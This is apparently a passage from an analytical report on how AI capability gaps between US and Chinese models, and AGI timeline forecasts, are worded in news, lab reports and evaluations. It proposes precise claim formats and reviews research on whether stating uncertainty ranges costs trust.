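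Later stories have the same problem, and they don't include a figure that would make the claim precise. The headline of *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), a 15 September Associated Press story carried by ABC News, says that China "closes the technology gap with the US". The text says that China is "rapidly catching up" and quotes a researcher who calls the gap "narrow and fragile". It also reports that Kimi K3 fell from third to ninth in the Artificial Analysis ranking after its July release, as US labs released newer models. The story doesn't give the lag in months.

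Sometimes a shorter phrase is accurate on only one measure. In July, Chow reported that the US lead had seemingly shrunk "from months to weeks". That fits Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index, but on Epoch AI's index the lag was more than four months.

### Whether the wording moved markets or policy

There is no direct evidence that vague wording about the capability gap moved share prices, though prices did move when DeepSeek released V4. Fortune (2026) reported that shares in SMIC, which makes Huawei's AI chips, rose 10 percent in Hong Kong, while MiniMax and Knowledge Atlas, two of DeepSeek's Chinese competitors, fell by more than 9 percent. Investors had plenty of other reasons to react. V4 was cheap and ran on Huawei's chips, and a stronger DeepSeek is bad for its local rivals whether it trails the US by three months or eight.

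DeepSeek's R1 had a much larger effect in January 2025, when Nvidia lost about $600 billion of its market value in a day. The Next Web attributes the fall to investors rethinking how much computing power a leading model needs. Investors were reacting to reported training costs, so a more exact statement of the lag might have changed nothing.

There is even less evidence that vague language affects policy. McGuire's argument for closing loopholes drew on DeepSeek's number, not on a vague phrase. Anthropic and critics of the controls also cite the gap, but there is no sign that a government changed a rule because of how someone described it. Officials also see private briefings and intelligence, so headlines are unlikely to be their only source.

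The closest experimental evidence is Teigen and Brun's migraine study, in which the choice of phrase changed what people recommended. However, advising a patient is very different from setting export policy.

Researchers could test the claim for AI fairly cheaply by showing officials or investors the same article under one of three headlines, "trails by 3 to 6 months", "months, not years" or "closes the gap", then asking them to estimate the lag and make a decision. Market effects would be harder to isolate, because news of a model arrives together with the words describing it. But different outlets often run the same wire story under their own headlines, so researchers could compare what their readers believe afterwards, if they could account for how those readers already differed.

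## How labs and forecasters could state gaps and dates precisely

Editors will keep shortening claims about AI, so what readers see depends partly on the original wording. If a lab or forecaster puts every necessary part of a claim in one sentence, headline writers have an exact statement to shorten.

### A form for gap claims

eWeek's *A New, Cheaper Chinese AI Model Puts New Pressure on OpenAI, Anthropic* (6 July 2026) described Chinese models as "no longer far behind on performance", using GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, as its example. CAISI finished testing the same model two days later, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives most of the details that the phrase leaves out.

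| A gap claim should state | For GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|
| Both models and their release dates | GLM-5.2, 16 June 2026; OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 |
| The capability and the test suite | Overall ability on CAISI's 15 benchmarks, July 2026 version |
| Who ran the tests | CAISI |
| The direction of the lag | Backward, from GLM-5.2's release to GPT-5.2's |
| A central figure with an interval | 6 months, roughly 5 to 7 |
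| Whether unreleased models count | No |

CAISI found GLM-5.2's overall capabilities "similar" to those of GPT-5.2, which came out 187 days (6.1 months) earlier. CAISI itself gives no figure in months.

Calculating the interval around the lag takes more work. In CAISI's May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the difference between two capability ratings had a 95 percent margin of about 40 points. CAISI rated V4 Pro at 800 and judged it similar to GPT-5. If GPT-5 was also near 800, the US frontier rose by about 33 points a month between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6, rated 999, in February 2026. At that rate, 40 points equals 1.2 months. If GLM-5.2's rating is about as uncertain, its lag is 6 months, plus or minus about a month.

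The eWeek phrase can now become a full claim:

> On CAISI's 15 benchmarks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (June 2026) did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025), which puts it 6 months (5 to 7) behind the best publicly released US models.

A headline version is "GLM-5.2 trails best public US models by 6 months, US tests find". It has twelve words, the same as The Next Web's *A cheap Chinese AI model is closing in on Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). It omits the dates, the interval and the direction, though most people read "trails by" as looking backward. It keeps the tester because Z.ai's own account implies a very different lag. Z.ai put GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which were 61 and 19 days old at the time.

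### A form for timeline claims

A timeline claim needs an event with resolution criteria, the dates by which the forecaster sees a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of it, and the date of the forecast. If the forecast depends on a condition, such as no deliberate slowdown, the claim should include that too.

The invented headline "AGI expected in 2033" could have come from Metaculus in late October 2025, when its users gave June 2033 as the median date for the first general AI system. The page also showed the 25 percent date, October 2028, and the 75 percent date, June 2045. It did not show the 10 and 90 percent dates, but they can be estimated.

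1. The three published dates were about 2.95, 7.6 and 19.6 years away.
2. Each is about 2.6 times as far away as the one before. A log-normal curve, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale of time, has this property.
3. On that curve, the 10 and 90 percent dates differ from the median by a factor of about 6.
4. The 10 percent date is therefore 1.3 years away, in early 2027, and the 90 percent date is about 46 years away, around 2071.

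The full claim would read:

In late October 2025, Metaculus users collectively estimated a 10 percent chance that someone would announce an AI system meeting the site's four tests by early 2027, a 50 percent chance by June 2033 and a 90 percent chance by about 2071.

"Forecasters see 10% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2033, 90% by 2071" is short enough for a headline, as long as the first paragraph describes the four tests. If only one date fits, it should be the median with its probability, as in "even odds of AGI by 2033". Keeping only the 10 percent date would turn the claim back into "as early as 2027".

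A forecaster who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the event never happens has no 90 percent date, and should state that chance instead of inventing a year.

### How current documents score

The table scores four published comparisons against the gap form, with one point for each part included and half a point for each part partly included.

| Part of the claim | CAISI on GLM-5.2 | AISI on open-weight models | Anthropic on Fable 5.2 | OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra |
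|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models and dates | yes | yes | names only | one model |
| Capability and tests | yes | yes | yes | no test |
| Who ran the tests | yes | yes | partly | no |
| Direction | yes | yes | no lag given | no |
| Figure with interval | intervals on scores only | a range, but not an interval | scores only | no |
| Unreleased models | partly | partly | partly | no |
| Score out of 6 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 1 |

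#### CAISI

CAISI's report compares Z.ai's claims about GLM-5.2 with CAISI's own findings. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on a private software test. The report also gives each model's release month, the limit on how much text it could process, and the settings CAISI used to run it.

The margins on the test results could still mislead a careful reader. The table gives a score of 39.3 ± 2.9 percent on a set of 285 hacking puzzles, for example, but doesn't say what the margin means. It works out to one standard error, so a 95 percent interval would be about twice as wide. The margins on the ratings in CAISI's May report, however, were 95 percent intervals.

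CAISI also changed its tests. The 15 benchmarks it used in July cover cybersecurity, software, science and mathematics, but not ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which V4 Pro had done badly in May. A reader who sees "about 8 months" for V4 Pro and works out 6 for GLM-5.2 cannot conclude that China narrowed the gap by two months, because the tests and the method of estimating the gap both changed. The form therefore includes the version of the test suite.

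The last problem is deciding which models count as frontier models. CAISI defines a frontier model as one that beats every earlier release from the same country. Its tables include Claude Mythos Preview, which had a limited release, but the report doesn't say whether that model counts. This makes no difference for GLM-5.2, since GPT-5.2 came out months before Mythos Preview, but it could change a trend line fitted to the leading US models.

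#### The UK's AI Security Institute

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro "4 to 7 months" behind the frontier in cybersecurity, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It names the matching models and their dates, and warns that the result does not cover other skills and that the set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly.

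The range combines results from two kinds of test, though it looks like a margin of error. GLM-5.2 was 4 months behind on 70 short hacking tasks and nearly 7 behind on long simulated attacks, which AISI treats as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. V4 Pro falls outside the range on the simulated attacks. Its lag there was more than 7 months, because it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was 7 months older and not at the frontier in hacking. For GLM-5.2, "4 months on short tasks, 7 on long attacks" would have been as brief and more accurate.

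#### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares its November model with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and two older Claude models on 14 benchmarks. It includes tests on which Anthropic's model trailed, such as one of business workflows, where Gemini scored 53.9 percent and Fable 51.4. The notes mark scores from a different effort setting. They also disclose that each lab's result on one hacking test comes from different tasks, so those scores aren't really comparable.

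The page doesn't give release dates or margins of error, and seven of the 14 results for Gemini are missing. It doesn't state a lag, so it isn't vague in the way a headline is, but readers can't work out a lag from it.

System cards, the safety reports that labs publish with new models, often compare a model with the same company's earlier ones. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that Mythos 5.1 "substantially outperforms" Claude Opus 5 on almost all of the card's cyber evaluations. That comparison makes sense in a safety report, which assesses whether the new model is more dangerous than the last one, but it doesn't show how Mythos 5.1 compares with rival companies' models.

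OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls the model "the best model for software engineering to date" without saying in that sentence which test or rivals it means. A customer quoted beneath the claim reports state-of-the-art results on internal coding benchmarks, which outsiders cannot check. The ranking also depends on the test. In Anthropic's later table, Astra beats Claude Opus 5.5 on one coding benchmark (65.5 to 62.3 percent) and loses on another (42.8 to 45.5).

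OpenAI's system card for Astra includes a dated list of corrections, a practice the others could adopt. The 22 September entry corrects health benchmark scores that a misconfiguration had distorted, so anyone who had calculated a gap from the old scores could see that they needed to recalculate it.

#### Metaculus

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* meets the first requirement of the timeline form because it has detailed resolution criteria. In early December 2026, it showed a "current estimate" of 15 April 2030 from 1,900 forecasters, but the page did not say next to the date that this was a median. An exact day also suggests far more precision than the forecast has. In the October 2025 version, the middle half of the distribution was nearly 17 years wide.

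The date of the forecast matters as much as the date in it.

| When | 25 percent date | Median | 75 percent date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | October 2026 | 4 April 2030 | April 2038 |
| Late October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 |
| Early December 2026 | not in the headline | 15 April 2030 | not in the headline |

The first and last medians are 11 days apart, but in between, forecasters moved the date three years later and then back again. The remaining wait also shrank from about five years to a little over three. Someone who saw only the first and last medians might miss both changes.

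The type of average matters too. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market that copies the Metaculus question and its criteria, displays an "expected" year of 2036. If that is a mean, a long tail of late dates would make it later than the median, so the two sites' forecasts may differ less than their headline numbers do.

### A fixed vocabulary for gaps

Intelligence agencies tie words such as "likely" to ranges of probability, and evaluators could tie words to ranges of lag in the same way. The possible draft below uses the backward-looking lag and Epoch AI's usual pace of 14 points a year.

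| Term | Lag | Equivalent in ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| "level" | under 2 months | under 2.3 |
| "close behind" | 2 to under 6 months | 2.3 to under 7 |
| "trailing" | 6 to under 12 months | 7 to under 14 |
| "a generation behind" | 12 months or more | 14 or more |

The last term, "a generation", is the hardest to define because its length varies. GPT-5 came out almost 29 months after GPT-4, but GPT-6 Astra came out only about 13 months after GPT-5. Twelve months is close to the more recent gap.

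Applying the draft to GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 gives these results:

| Model and measure | Lag | Term |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, CAISI overall | 6.1 months | "trailing" |
| GLM-5.2, CAISI cybersecurity (level with Opus 4.6) | 4.3 months | "close behind" |
| GLM-5.2, AISI simulated attacks | 6.7 months | "trailing" |
| Kimi K3 at release, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months | "level" |
| Kimi K3 at release, ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months | "close behind" |
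| Kimi K3 on 1 September, ECI | 5.9 to 6.8 months | either "close behind" or "trailing" |
| Kimi K3 at release, very hard mathematics | over 7 months | "trailing" or worse |

K3 gets three different terms on its release day, depending on the test, so a writer would still have to name the test. The scale also has no term for a Chinese model that leads, as K3 did in web design. GLM-5.2's overall lag is only a few days past the cutoff between "close behind" and "trailing", but its margin of error is about a month.

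Overlapping margins of error are not enough to call two models "level". In Epoch AI's data from the spring, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, with an interval of 148.4 to 159.3, and GPT-5.5, released three days later, scored 158.2, with an interval of 155.4 to 165.8. The intervals overlap, but the 6.6-point gap corresponds to more than five months of progress.

An evaluator could use such a scale to keep its own reports consistent, but it would probably add little for other readers. People mostly understood probability scales when the number appeared next to the word, and "trails by 6 months" is shorter than "trailing (6 to 12 months)". Nobody has tested how people read "trailing" or "a generation behind", so the ranges above could be far from ordinary usage.

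### What the forms cannot prevent

A lab can fill in every line of the gap form and still mislead by choosing a favorable test. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article on GLM-5.2, reports that the model came second on Arena's web development ranking, behind only Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 was a week old when GLM-5.2 came out. Z.ai could therefore have completed the form truthfully and reported that GLM-5.2 was one week behind the frontier. On PostTrainBench, which asks an agent to improve other language models, GLM-5.2 beat both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, so it had no lag on that test.

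Claims based on such results spread easily. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that GLM-5.2 could match the agentic capabilities of models like Opus 4.8. But on PortBench, CAISI's private software test, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7 percent. The best protection against such claims is a test suite that someone other than the developer chose before the model came out, as CAISI says it did for its evaluation of V4 Pro. A developer that uses its own tests could at least report its worst result along with its best.

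One overall figure also hides differences between skills, even when the tester is neutral. On CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was about 6 months behind overall but only about 4 months behind in hacking. A security agency that read only the first number would expect to have about two more months to prepare than it does. A claim could give the overall lag and the shortest and longest lag for any skill. It may also need to include prices. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, so the older US model was behind for some customers.

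Secrecy is a problem only for the line about unreleased models, because including them would reveal that they exist and roughly how good they are. A lab can avoid this by writing "released models only", which also makes clear what the figure leaves out. A speaker who claims a bigger lead because of secret models would have to leave the interval blank, and readers could judge the claim with that in mind.

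### Whether ranges cost trust

Labs and officials may fear that admitting a margin of error will make them look incompetent. Most of the evidence suggests that a numerical range does little harm, and less than a vague admission of uncertainty.

In the first experiment in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, others also saw a minimum and maximum, and a third group saw a sentence saying the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

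| What people read | Average trust in the number | Average trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate with the sentence | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The differences between the first two rows were not statistically significant. People's prior beliefs about a topic affected how much they trusted the facts but not how they reacted to the uncertainty, which is encouraging for a subject as contested as AI. The Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news* reports that calling the figure an estimate and adding its range worked best in a field experiment on the BBC News website.

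Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found much the same in a larger study across 12 countries, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. They told 10,519 people that about 17 percent of those aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" slightly lowered trust in the number and did not affect trust in the source. Saying only that there was some uncertainty could lower both. A second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, found that ranges had a similarly small effect on trust in projections of future deaths, which are closer to AI timelines.

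The findings are mixed. Kerr and colleagues cite a study in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than those who saw a single number. *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* describes research in which discussing uncertainty made a source seem more honest to 66 percent of participants, but it can make a source seem less competent to some.

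There are two further reasons for caution in applying the experiments to AI claims. They used official or scientific figures, and readers may be more suspicious of a company that reports how far ahead it is. They also tested margins of error, which *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* distinguishes from disagreement between sources. With V4 Pro, readers faced both margins of error and a disagreement between DeepSeek and CAISI.

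The more serious problem may be that readers don't use the range. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of a range, and people judged the number about equally uncertain either way. They suggest that readers without context could not tell whether a range was wide or narrow. A reader might therefore treat "6 months (5 to 7)" and "6 months (2 to 10)" alike. Stating what the range means for a decision could help, as in "6 months (2 to 10), so it may already be nearly level".

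### Outside assessors as checkers

In autumn 2026, labs began to let outsiders see information needed to check these claims. METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the METR staff held about 15 interviews, saw internal test scores and took no payment.

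In August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public phrase gave an exact limit and may well have been true, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.2. The gap form would have required Anthropic to give a central figure.

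METR also checked the conclusion that depended on the figure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of July posed low catastrophic risks, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR's estimate has most of what a good claim needs. It covers well-specified tasks and compares the recent pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR concluded that the pace had about doubled, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) summarised this as Anthropic developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year ago, which keeps the central figure but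 omits the tasks, the baseline and the range.

Assessors with this kind of access could confirm when a lab finished a model and how it scored, and therefore whether a claimed lead in unreleased models exists. Publishing their findings is harder, because the lab may redact them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and that it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative to avoid helping other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions and say when a finding depended on redacted material. Under the same rules, METR could probably publish a short verdict such as "the lab's records support its stated lead", though readers would have to trust METR's judgment.

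Measuring a gap also requires assessing the labs on both sides of it. OpenAI said in November that METR and three other organisations would assess it as well, so METR might eventually compare unreleased models at two leading US labs, if both companies let it combine what it learned. No such arrangement covers Chinese labs.

Information about one side would still narrow the range. Suppose assessors confirm that a US lab held a model back for 42 days after finishing it, and a Chinese lab held its equivalent back for 0 to 42 days. The lag between completion dates is then 0 to 42 days longer than the lag between release dates, so a release lag of 5 months means a completion lag of 5 to 6.4 months.
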